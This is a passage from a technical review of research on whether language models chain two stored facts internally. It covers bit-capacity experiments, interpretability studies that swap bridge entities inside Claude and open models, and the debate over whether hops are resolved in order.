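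### Counting stored facts in bits

If a model must store a fact twice, once for each hop, two-hop questions should take up more of its capacity. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, tested this in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* by measuring how much information models of different sizes could store.

They measured information in bits. If Bob's boss is equally likely to be any of 1,000 people, identifying the boss takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one half is still missing one bit. The information a model has stored is therefore the dataset's total bits minus the bits the model is still missing. Earlier research had found that transformers can memorise about 2 bits per parameter.

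Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people with 17 relations each, such as "boss" and "mother", and every relation leads to one of the same 1,000 people. The 17,000 facts contain about 169,000 bits. The names add about 38,500, because the model must also learn which 1,000 of 400 billion possible names occur. How large a model has to be then depends on how it answers two-hop questions:

| Method | Bits to store | Parameters at 2 bits each |
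|---|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used for both hops | 208,000 | 104,000 |
| Two copies of each fact | 377,000 | 189,000 |
| A separate answer to every two-hop question | 2,919,000 | 1,459,000 |

Suppose a model with 189,000 parameters answers every question correctly. It would be storing 1.1 bits per parameter if it kept one copy of each fact, and 15 if it stored every chained answer separately. Only the assumption that it stores two copies of each fact gives the expected 2 bits.

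Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 250,000 people. When the models answered directly, the results best fitted the assumption that they stored each fact twice. When they wrote out the bridge entity, they appeared to hold more information than storing facts twice would allow, and the results approached those expected for a single copy. This is plausible because the written name re-enters the model at the first layer.

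The measurements are rough. On one-hop questions the models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter, so the benchmark itself was off by a fifth. The results also followed a curve instead of a straight line, and they were less consistent for 12-layer models than for 4-layer ones. The two-copy explanation is more convincing because the models also generalised as it predicts. They answered new combinations of familiar hops, but failed whenever one of the two facts had never appeared in that position in a training chain. This held even for the first hop. Ye and colleagues had found that models could eventually use first-hop facts learned alone, and nobody has explained the difference.

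Trained classifiers couldn't find the bridge entity in these models, even though the models answered new chained questions. Here too, failing to find it was only weak evidence that the models weren't chaining facts.

Some small models never learned to chain facts. When the training data had 4 relations per person instead of 17, they memorised each two-hop answer separately and learned almost none of the single facts. Training included ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, so memorising the two-hop answers reduced the models' errors faster than learning the single facts. The memorised answers used up the models' capacity, and to learn the single facts they would first have had to get worse at the two-hop questions.

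### Larger models and missing links

A larger model has room to store every fact twice, but also to memorise its training data. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked for the size at which models best infer facts missing from that data. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, a model should infer that A is C's grandfather. They trained models of many sizes on facts from the Freebase database and on artificial sets of facts, and had them pick each missing entity from ten options.

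Larger models always fitted the training data better, but their errors on the missing facts decreased with size only up to a point, then increased if training went on for long. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to overfitting. If training stopped in time, a larger model could match the best smaller one but not beat it. The pattern was clearest when random numbers replaced the names, and noisier with English sentences.

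The size of the smallest sufficient model depended on how hard the collection was to search. Wang and colleagues measured this difficulty as the uncertainty, in bits, about where a path that follows the collection's rules will lead. They found that a model needs one parameter for about every 0.008 bits, so a collection with a million bits of uncertainty would need about 125 million parameters. This is 250 times as many parameters per bit as memorising takes, although the bits measure different things in the two cases.

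These results give little reason to expect a larger commercial model to chain facts less well. The models here trained repeatedly on one small collection, which encourages overfitting, whereas commercial models learn from far more varied text. The task also differs from a two-hop question because the model is given only "grandfather" and has to learn which two relations that combines.

### People who never appear in a chain

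Much of the evidence that a model must be trained on chains of facts comes from data made of meaningless tokens. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested the claim with English biographies. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They divided the people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friend and enemy.

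In one study, researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch on five differently worded biographies of each person, then fine-tuned them to answer questions. The models answered 97% of one-hop questions correctly but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters did equally badly on the two-hop questions.

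Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of adding text about the first group to the original training. Eight included chained statements. Some of these statements left out the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", and others named it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". The researchers wrote them in English, as triples, or both. The ninth only restated single facts as triples. The table shows two-hop accuracy in percent for five of the nine. For the first group, it covers only people whom the researchers had kept out of the fine-tuning questions.

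| Added text | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| English, friend unnamed | 54 | 1 |
| English, friend named | 2 | 2 |
| Triples, friend unnamed | 71 | 1 |
| Triples, friend named | 2 | 2 |
| All four | 76 | 1 |

None of the nine raised the second group above 2%. A version of the model built on Meta's Llama design showed the same pattern.

The 76% may not show much chaining either. The people in that test were new only to the fine-tuning. Earlier training had already included chained statements about their group, so the model could have memorised some of the answers. Three other results point the same way:

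- Only statements that left out the friend's name helped. These link a person directly to the friend's birthplace.
- Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 to 2%.
- When the model answered both one-hop questions correctly, it got the two-hop question right 60% of the time, less than its overall 76%. A model that chains facts should do better when it knows both, though differences in scoring may have affected the comparison.

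Karmim and colleagues themselves conclude that the added text probably taught associations about particular people and not a reusable way of composing facts.

They argue that latent composition requires exposure to chains. Their design can't show which exposure is missing, because people in the second group had friends only in that group, so neither fact in their chains had ever appeared in a chained statement. Linking some of them to friends in the first group would show whether exposure of the second fact is enough, as the experiments with meaningless tokens suggest. In some versions, the added text also crowded out the biographies, and one-hop accuracy for the second group fell to as low as 37%. Missing facts can explain part of the failure there, but not in the versions where accuracy stayed at 75% or more.

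Karmim and colleagues also note that they used only small models, two relations between people and one mixing ratio for each kind of added text, and that they didn't try other training methods such as reinforcement learning. They leave open whether ordinary long documents, which often mention related facts together, could replace explicit chained statements. If so, much larger models trained on such text might learn to chain facts that these models couldn't.

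### When both facts are in the prompt

Allen-Zhu's birth-year test, from the previous section, puts both facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have memorized them. The 8-billion-parameter transformers still scored only about 50%, the score a model would get by always ruling out one wrong year and guessing between the other two.

Allen-Zhu trained 64 models, including state-space models and other designs without standard attention. On a one-hop version whose prompt stated the birth year directly and contained no unrelated text, the models trained on 1 trillion tokens scored at least 99.1%. On the two-hop question, all but the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. Changing the wording or combining attention with other kinds of layer didn't make two-hop answers reliable.

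The result concerns models straight after pretraining, and it shows only how little chaining they had learned from that amount of general text. An 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000, so finding out when the skill would become reliable is expensive. The transformers' design was hardly the obstacle, since the 8-billion-parameter ones had 32 layers and, in theory, three are enough to follow two links in a prompt. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters learned a multi-hop look-up task almost perfectly from artificial data full of such tasks. That model had an extra component that mixes neighbouring tokens, but the larger transformers with the same component still didn't answer the birth-year question reliably.

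## 2025–2026: Changing the intermediate step inside production models

The early repair experiments tested whether supplying a bridge entity that the model had missed would correct a wrong answer. Starting in 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a more telling test on questions that the company's commercial models already answered correctly. Without changing the question, they replaced the bridge entity inside the model with a different one and checked whether the answer changed to match.

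### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have reached this answer through the bridge entity, Texas, or memorised it from a similar sentence.

To find out which route the model took, Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal components that contributed to an answer and how they influenced one another. A model's neurons are awkward to use in such a diagram because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers, using a method from their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The substitute imitates the output of those layers with 30 million units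 called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, then grouped similar ones, such as those for Texas.

In the graph for this prompt, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features that make the model name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features promote "Austin". A second path runs directly from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model both reasons in two steps here and uses a shortcut. Yang and colleagues had expected something similar, writing that several pathways contribute to each answer.

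The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that weren't capitals.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The same swap worked with other places, although they had to activate the features more strongly for places that weren't US states, perhaps because those fit less naturally into a question about a state.

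A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't produce "Sacramento", so this result is much better evidence of chaining than being able to read "Texas" inside the model. But the California features came from a prompt whose answer was Sacramento, so they may have carried part of that answer. The intervention was also artificially strong, so it shows that the two-step path can decide the answer, but not how much that path normally contributes compared with the shortcut.

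### What an attribution graph leaves out

The substitute doesn't reproduce the feed-forward layers exactly. Lindsey and colleagues add the difference back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also take the attention patterns from the original model as given. The graph can therefore show that information about Texas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to the position that held it, which is a large part of explaining how it answers a chained question.

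Lindsey and colleagues then remove the less important features and group the rest by hand, so the published diagram is far simpler than the computation. A path of several arrows in the diagram may not exist in the original model. Some of the tests can't detect this, because holding the early layers at chosen values makes certain effects agree with the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

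The researchers estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were ones where it had worked. The Dallas example shows that a production model can chain two facts internally, but not how often this happens.

### The Jacobian lens

A larger test required a quicker way to find the bridge entity. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues presented one, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is the refined logit lens used in the experiment with the Spanish passage.

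Suppose an experimenter slightly changes one number in a model's vector after some middle layer and lets the remaining layers run. The numbers in the final layer's vector will all shift a little, both at that position and at later ones. Doing this for each number in turn gives a table of shifts, called a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over many positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

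J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(l, t) is the vector after layer l at position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read a vector h from layer l, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) · h))

where norm and W are the same rescaling and fixed matrix that the logit lens uses. The only addition is J(l), which first translates the middle-layer vector into the final format. Averaging over many passages removes what a vector happens to do in one sentence and keeps what it generally disposes the model to say. Including later positions helps because a bridge entity is seldom the very next word.

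On one two-hop prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red", at successively later layers. The logit lens produced only fragments of words until more than halfway through the network. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output, showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and mostly missed "Mars". *J-Space* reports a smaller difference between the Jacobian and logit lenses for the open model Gemma 3 4B on the prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 of 34, a few layers before the logit lens showed "spider". But the Jacobian lens also produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing to read or the lens can't read what is there.

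### Exchanging a spider for an ant

The lens also gives each token a direction at each layer. Moving a vector in the "spider" direction makes the model, on average, more likely to say "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues use these directions to exchange one concept for another:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the directions for "spider" and "ant". Multiplying the vector h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives c, whose two numbers measure how much of each direction h contains. σ swaps these numbers. If h contains 5 units of spider and 1 of ant, the new vector h′ contains 1 of spider and 5 of ant. The part of h at right angles to both directions does not change.

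The swap changes only two numbers at each position and layer where the experimenters apply it, so it comes close to the test that copying a whole vector can't provide.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the model's internal representation of "spider" is swapped for that of "ant", it answers 6, the number of legs on an ant. Neither animal is named in the prompt or the answer.

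Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge entity. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top answer became the one that fit the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded less often in all three models.

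A random disturbance would rarely produce the one answer that fits the new entity, so these rates are strong evidence that the second hop often uses the bridge entity. The failures are harder to interpret. The model may have reached its answer another way, or the lens may have found only an approximate direction for the concept, leaving too much of the original in place.

### Does the swap bring the answer with it?

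The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly and the model wouldn't need to look anything up. The same doubt applies to the California features.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the bridge entities in Sonnet 4.5 works only because it also partly swaps the answers. They compared the bridge swap with a direct swap of the answers at different depths. If the bridge swap worked only in this way, both swaps should take effect at the same layers. But the bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal before looking up its number of legs.

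Anthropic also invited outside researchers to review the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, considers a subtler alternative in which a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might associate champagne with a general "Frenchness" and, in parallel, represent that the answer should be a capital city. Adding the two could give Paris without a second look-up. The single-layer network that linked Ann to Cara in the experiments on small transformers did something similar.

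Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Anthropic's models. If it were right, France and Paris would both express the same Frenchness, and swapping either should work about equally well at a given layer. But Nanda and two junior researchers got different results when they repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping the bridge entity at first seemed to have a weak effect on questions about facts, but on closer examination, swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda thinks the facts this model could chain were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris that are closely related inside the model.

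That may be right, but the best control against the Frenchness explanation has then succeeded only in a model that outsiders can't inspect. A poorly fitted lens probably doesn't explain why it failed elsewhere. Nanda's group averaged over 25 passages instead of 1,000, but in Anthropic's tests as few as 10 were enough to beat the other two lenses. Nanda still finds the evidence that models store intermediate results compelling, partly because of experiments that don't involve countries.

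The most useful of these for the present question is an arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The Jacobian lens shows 21, 42 and 49 inside the model, which are the results of the three operations. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the number 63 into Sonnet 4.5 in two different places:

- In place of 42, it made the model's first choice 70, which is 63 + 7.
- In place of 21, it made the first choice 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.

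An association between 63 and a particular answer can't easily explain both results. The model must have carried out the remaining operations on whichever number it received. This is stronger evidence against a simple sum of associations than any of the factual examples, in which "antness" plus "number of legs" might give 6. But it is only one example, and it involves calculation, where the model may not need to recall a stored fact at each step. Nanda's group also failed to replicate the arithmetic results on Qwen. Nanda says this could be due to a mistake in the experiment or to Qwen being a weaker model.

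### The small part of the vector that matters

The swaps show that the lens directions affect the answer, but a model might have another, equally good representation of the bridge entity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second representation without the lens. For China, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the other entities. The resulting direction, called a probe, should capture everything distinctive about the model's state when a prompt implies China.

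They split each probe in two. One part was the best approximation they could build from 25 lens directions, which usually accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. The other part was everything left over. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts:

| What they exchanged | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two names | 60% |
| The part of the probe built from lens directions | 61% |
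| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest of the probe, with the lens directions for the original entity held at their normal values | 6% |

The small part had as much effect as the lens directions themselves, while the large remainder had less than half as much. In the last row, the researchers swapped the remainder but prevented the swap from changing the lens directions in later layers, and nearly all of its effect disappeared. This suggests that the remainder changed the answer mainly by causing later layers to write the new entity into the lens directions.

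This affects how to interpret the earlier searches for the bridge entity. A classifier trained on whole vectors may recognise China mostly from components that contribute little to the answer, so even high accuracy can be weak evidence that the model uses China as a step.

The lens directions have an advantage in such a comparison because feed-forward layers in the middle of the network respond about ten times as strongly to them as to random directions. A change along them is therefore more likely to have an effect. Gurnee and colleagues see this as a sign that many parts of the network read from these directions. Even so, the method selects a direction for "China" by its effect on how likely the model is to say "China", and that alone wouldn't make the model answer "Beijing".

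### Removing the intermediate steps

Swapping the bridge entity can redirect the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model needs this kind of representation at all by removing it. At each position, over a range of layers, they found the ten most active lens directions and set the vector's component along each to zero. They exempted the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer.

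Sonnet 4.5 normally answered nearly all the two-hop prompts correctly, but its accuracy fell to almost zero when the intervention covered the widest range of layers. Its predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and it did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, finding answers in a passage and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

Removing these directions also affected performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, much more when the model had to answer directly than when it wrote out its working. One would expect this if a chain of thought moves intermediate results out of the network and into the written text.

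The fall to near zero is less specific to chaining than it looks, because ten directions at every position can include the bridge entity, the relation, the topic and much else. Under the same treatment, Sonnet 4.5 also scored well below the smaller, untreated Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarising and TriviaQA, whose questions often require only one fact. Some of the two-hop failures may therefore come from damaged recall rather than damaged chaining. Asking the one-hop questions behind the same 50 prompts, under the same treatment, would distinguish the two. The swaps are better evidence about chaining because the model can still answer, and its new answer can be predicted from the swap.

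### Where swaps fail

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one swap works for many different look-ups. They swapped France for China inside the network on prompts about the country's capital ("the capital of France is"), language and continent. Sonnet 4.5 answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. These one-hop questions name the entity, so they test only whether a look-up can use a substitute from inside the network, as the second hop of a chain would have to.

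Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but rarely with animals and never with number words. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the original concept had usually been only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers in some other format, or the lens directions for number words may not match the ones it uses.

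Countries were also by far the easiest bridge entities in Yang and colleagues' shortcut-free questions, while years were the hardest. The two results may not be connected, because number words are different from years and a failed swap may be due as much to the lens as to the model.

A more general limit is that the lens has only one direction per token in the vocabulary, so it can find "spider" but not "John Lennon". The bridge entities in the 50 prompts are all single tokens. To get around this limit, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 words. Claude wrote short passages leading up to each word, and the researchers averaged the model's vectors at the point where the word was due. The model normally gives "Russian" as the nationality of the man who wrote *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, but it gives "German" when the researchers swap the Tchaikovsky template for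 the Beethoven one. On a larger set of prompts, the template lens worked about equally well whatever the length of the name, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as names got longer.

However, the earlier doubt applies again to these longer names. A vector averaged over passages that lead up to Beethoven's name could easily carry information related to Germany as well, and the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the final answer too early.

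Even when the lens produces the right words, it gives an unstructured list. For example, it could show both John Lennon and Yoko Ono in a middle layer without showing which the model has identified as the performer and which as the spouse.

### Open models and chosen questions

The basic method works outside Anthropic. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested it on 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's lens direction about halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100% of the words tested. The other model, Qwen3-8B, reached a similar rate at a later layer. This shows that the directions make models output the words they stand for, but not that models use those words as steps towards a different answer.

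The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, even after a refit on 150 sequences. Gurnee and colleagues also found their lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of Sonnet 4.5's layers, but they don't regard next-token prediction as its purpose. Because of this, and because GPT-2 is small and old, the post is weak evidence against using the lens to find intermediate steps, though it suggests that the method may not suit every model.

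The choice of questions limits the conclusions more than the choice of lens does. Gurnee and colleagues needed prompts that the models already answered well, with a known bridge entity that fits into one token. A 70% success rate on such prompts doesn't show how often Sonnet 4.5 chains facts in general. It also can't explain why models fail on other questions, since a model that gets a chained question wrong may never have produced a bridge entity to swap.

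## 2024–2026: The dispute over whether hops are resolved in order

In Claude, swapping the bridge entity took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests the model completes the first hop before the second. Some researchers doubt that this order holds in general, especially for chains of more than two facts.

The sequential and parallel accounts differ on how a model answers MQuAKE's question about where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. On the sequential account, the model identifies Andrew Stanton, uses deeper layers to get from Stanton to Pixar, and uses still deeper ones to get from Pixar to Emeryville. On the parallel account, the words of the question bring up many candidates at once, perhaps including Stanton, Pixar and Emeryville, and later layers select the one that fits. The answer could therefore be available before the model has worked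 out every intermediate entity. Biran and colleagues favour the sequential account for two-hop questions but expect that other pathways exist too.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly and whose single-hop questions it also answered correctly, which left 408 for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3. They used Patchscopes to look for each entity in the chain at two positions, the last token of the starting entity (e.g. "WALL-E") and the last token of the question. They recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared.

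If the model works hop by hop, the first bridge entity should appear at "WALL-E" in an earlier layer than the answer does at the end of the question. The table gives the average earliest layer at which each appears. Of the questions where Patchscopes found both entities, the last column gives the share in which the answer appeared first in Llama 3.

| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge entity | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3: first bridge entity | Llama 3: answer | Llama 3: answer first |
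|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues call the reversed order layer-order inversion. In Llama 3, the answer to four-hop questions appeared on average at about layer 4, more than a layer before the first bridge entity. In no other case, including any with GPT-J, did the answer come before the first bridge entity on average. In three-hop questions, however, the answer appeared before the second bridge entity in both models, by almost three layers in Llama 3 and a fifth of a layer in GPT-J.

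The paper reports no inversion in two-hop questions. This is true on average, but the answer still came first in 37% of the individual two-hop questions. Either those questions break the sequential order, or the measurement is noisy enough to make it look that way. The rise to 70% with four hops is better evidence of inversion, provided the noise doesn't also increase with the number of hops.

### Recall and extraction

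To explain the early answers, Liu and colleagues extend the account of one-hop recall by Geva and colleagues. In their version, shallow feed-forward layers recall facts at every token, not only at the starting entity. The last token can draw on all the words before it, so it may bring up facts from late in the chain directly. Deeper attention layers then extract the answer from everything the model has recalled. The probability of an answer is a sum over the paths π that could lead to it:

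P(answer | question) = Σ P(π | question) · P(answer | π, question)

On one path, the model works through the question hop by hop, and on another it recalls the answer directly. On this view, earlier experiments found an orderly sequence because the hop-by-hop path is usually the most probable one for two-hop questions. Evidence of sequential chaining can't refute the formula, because the formula includes that path. The dispute is therefore about how much each path contributes.

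To test this, Liu and colleagues ran each question a second time with random noise added to the starting entity, then copied single vectors from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing vectors in shallow layers at the last few tokens caused a larger drop than replacing them at the starting entity, and the drop grew with the number of hops. Replacing the output of deep attention layers at the last token also had a clear effect, as expected from the extraction step.

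The GPT-J result is evidence that the model doesn't just guess the answer from the relation words. The copied vectors differ from the originals only because of the noise added to the starting entity, so information about that entity must already have reached the last tokens. The model could still be using a stored association between the first and last entities.

In Llama 3, however, which showed the clearest inversion, the shallow vectors at the last tokens mattered much less than those at the starting entity, so the model made little use of the early signal. The model that did depend on that signal showed the usual order on average. Liu and colleagues describe the role of the signal as a hypothesis.

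### Noise, guesses and shortcuts

A 32-layer model is unlikely to have finished four look-ups by layer 4, so if the answer is there, it probably came from a shortcut. Ju and colleagues found that MQuAKE contains many pairs of first and last entities that often appear together in text, and Liu and colleagues didn't remove these questions. Liu and colleagues' results may therefore show that direct associations compete with chaining, without showing that chaining happens out of order.

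The answer may also be absent from the vectors where Patchscopes appears to find it. Patchscopes descriptions can include an entity by accident, especially when the vectors come from shallow layers. Liu and colleagues note that these descriptions often mention common countries and cities, which may happen to be part of the chain. A single chance mention can set the result of a measure based on the earliest layer. If long chains end in a country or city more often than short ones, this noise would also make inversion more common as chains get longer.

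To reduce the noise, they kept only the tenth of the descriptions that most resembled the question. The answer still came first in Llama 3's four-hop questions, but its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 when they filtered across the whole dataset, and to 0.8 when they filtered within each question. The filter can't remove guesses based on the question's topic, since those resemble the question too. A better check would measure how early the same descriptions name wrong answers of the same type, such as other capitals.

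Two papers raise more general doubts about the method. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of a model's vectors added nothing to what the describing model could work out from the original input alone. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from Gong and colleagues that when Patchscopes describes a vector, familiar associations can override what the vector contains.

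### Several candidates for one hop

In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein proposed that a model could also process many bridge entities at once and still complete the hops in order. They asked Llama 2 13B for the first letter of a banana's colour. In the middle layers, the logit lens gave high scores to "yellow", "brown" and "green", and near the output it gave high scores to "y", "b" and "g" in the same order. The model seemed to apply the second hop to all three colours together.

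They tested the idea on the birthplace questions from Compositional Celebrities. For each type of question, they fitted a single matrix Q that predicts the scores of all possible answers at the output from the scores of the possible countries in a middle layer:

answer scores = Q · country scores

From about two-thirds of the way through the network, the country scores explained on average more than half of the variation in the answer scores. For the first digit of a calling code, they explained 86%. The same matrices made weaker but useful predictions for invented people, whose birthplaces the model couldn't know.

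The paper shows a correlation but does not test whether the country scores cause the answer scores, so the "Frenchness" explanation that Nanda considered could apply here too. That explanation works less well for letters, because "yellow" and "y" have little in common in meaning. The fitted model explained 41% of the variation on questions about the first letter of a celebrity's favourite vegetable, but only 28% on the same questions about fruit.

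In these experiments, the scores of the intermediate answers rose first, then fell as the scores of the final answers rose. The results therefore support the view that models consider several candidates in parallel within a hop, but they also fit the view that the hops are resolved in order.

Which account is right may depend on the question. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 on tasks it answered correctly. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym appeared clearly before the answer, but when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never became readable. In 82% of examples, the lens showed either a strong trace of the intermediate step or almost none.

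The trace tended to be missing in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the model's input vector for the subject gave a close approximation of its output vector for the answer. This property accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. The model may solve such tasks directly, without using the bridge entity. A director's name is harder to detect with the logit lens than a single word, but Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a version of Patchscopes and with interventions.

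### Do longer chains use more layers?

If models resolve hops in order, longer chains should need deeper layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this on MQuAKE, mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time, measured how much this changed the later layers' computations for subsequent tokens, and calculated the average depth of the layers that mattered. That depth did not increase with the number of hops.

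This is evidence against a strict rule of one hop per group of layers, but the measure is coarse because it averages over all the tokens of an answer, most of which may need no chaining. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) restricted the test to single-token answers about family relationships and found results that partly contradict those of Csordás and colleagues. The stories in its prompts state all the relationships, so it doesn't settle the question for facts stored in the model.

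Even a single hop may not have a fixed depth. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process a name such as "Angela Merkel" before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B could give her mother tongue. The set usually contained several layers with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, usually longer and deeper. If a second hop can use an alternative set, it may succeed even after the usual layers have run. But these results come from interventions on questions that name the person, so they don't show that a model uses the alternatives within a chain.

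### Back attention

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) describes in more detail how a second hop fails. The study used prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the model reads the entity before the relations. The vector at "mother" is therefore the same as in a one-hop question about Mozart's mother, and in the upper layers it already favours Maria, the answer to that question.

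For 568 such chains, they compared the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave to three names. The model ranked the right answer (Leopold in this example) highest in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (Maria) in 42.4%, and the starting person's spouse (Mozart's wife Constanze) in 5.3%.

When the model wrongly preferred the bridge entity, at about layer 28 of 32 the last token drew heavily on the vector at the first relation. The remaining layers made Leopold somewhat more likely, but made Maria more likely still. This partly supports the "hopping too late" hypothesis. The upper layers held some knowledge for the second hop, but it was too weak to overcome the bridge entity.

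As a remedy, Yu and colleagues proposed back attention, which gives an early layer access to vectors from later layers. The model runs once, the early layer attends to the later layers' vectors at every position, and the model then runs again. When they added back attention to layer 6 of Llama 3 8B and trained only the new component, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8%. For the Mozart question, the component learned to take information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother", as the sequential account would predict.

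The baseline is the model before this training, so some of the gain may come from practice on the task. The second run also gives the network more computation. Liu and colleagues can also explain the improvement, since they interpret back-patching as strengthening early recall of facts from late in the chain.

### Bridge routing heads

If a model completes the first hop before the second, some component has to carry the bridge entity to where it is used in the second hop. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that do this in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They used questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, keeping only those that passed a word-deletion screen like that of Biran and colleagues and for which the model could recall both facts.

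They estimated each head's importance by how strongly a small change in its output would affect the model's error on three kinds of question. The score for a head is

score = z(first hop) + z(two-hop) − z(second hop)

where z is the head's importance relative to the average head, in standard deviations. For the capital of Stephen Harper's country, the first-hop question asks for his country, and the second-hop question asks for the capital of Canada. A high score means that a head matters when the model has to work out "Canada" but not when the question supplies it.

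Of the heads that scored highly in all five languages, Kim and colleagues kept those whose removal hurt the model. This left 70 general heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen, out of 5,120 in each. They then removed these heads together by replacing each head's output with its average. In the four languages other than English, the typical probability of the right answer fell to between 13% and 43% of its previous value. The model's loss increased 39 to 89 times as much as it did when random heads were removed from the same layers.

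The heads are important for these questions, but the test doesn't show that they carry the bridge entity. The researchers chose them partly for their importance to two-hop questions, and ranking heads by this importance alone gives almost the same order. Asking the second-hop questions on their own with the same heads removed would show whether the damage is specific to chaining.

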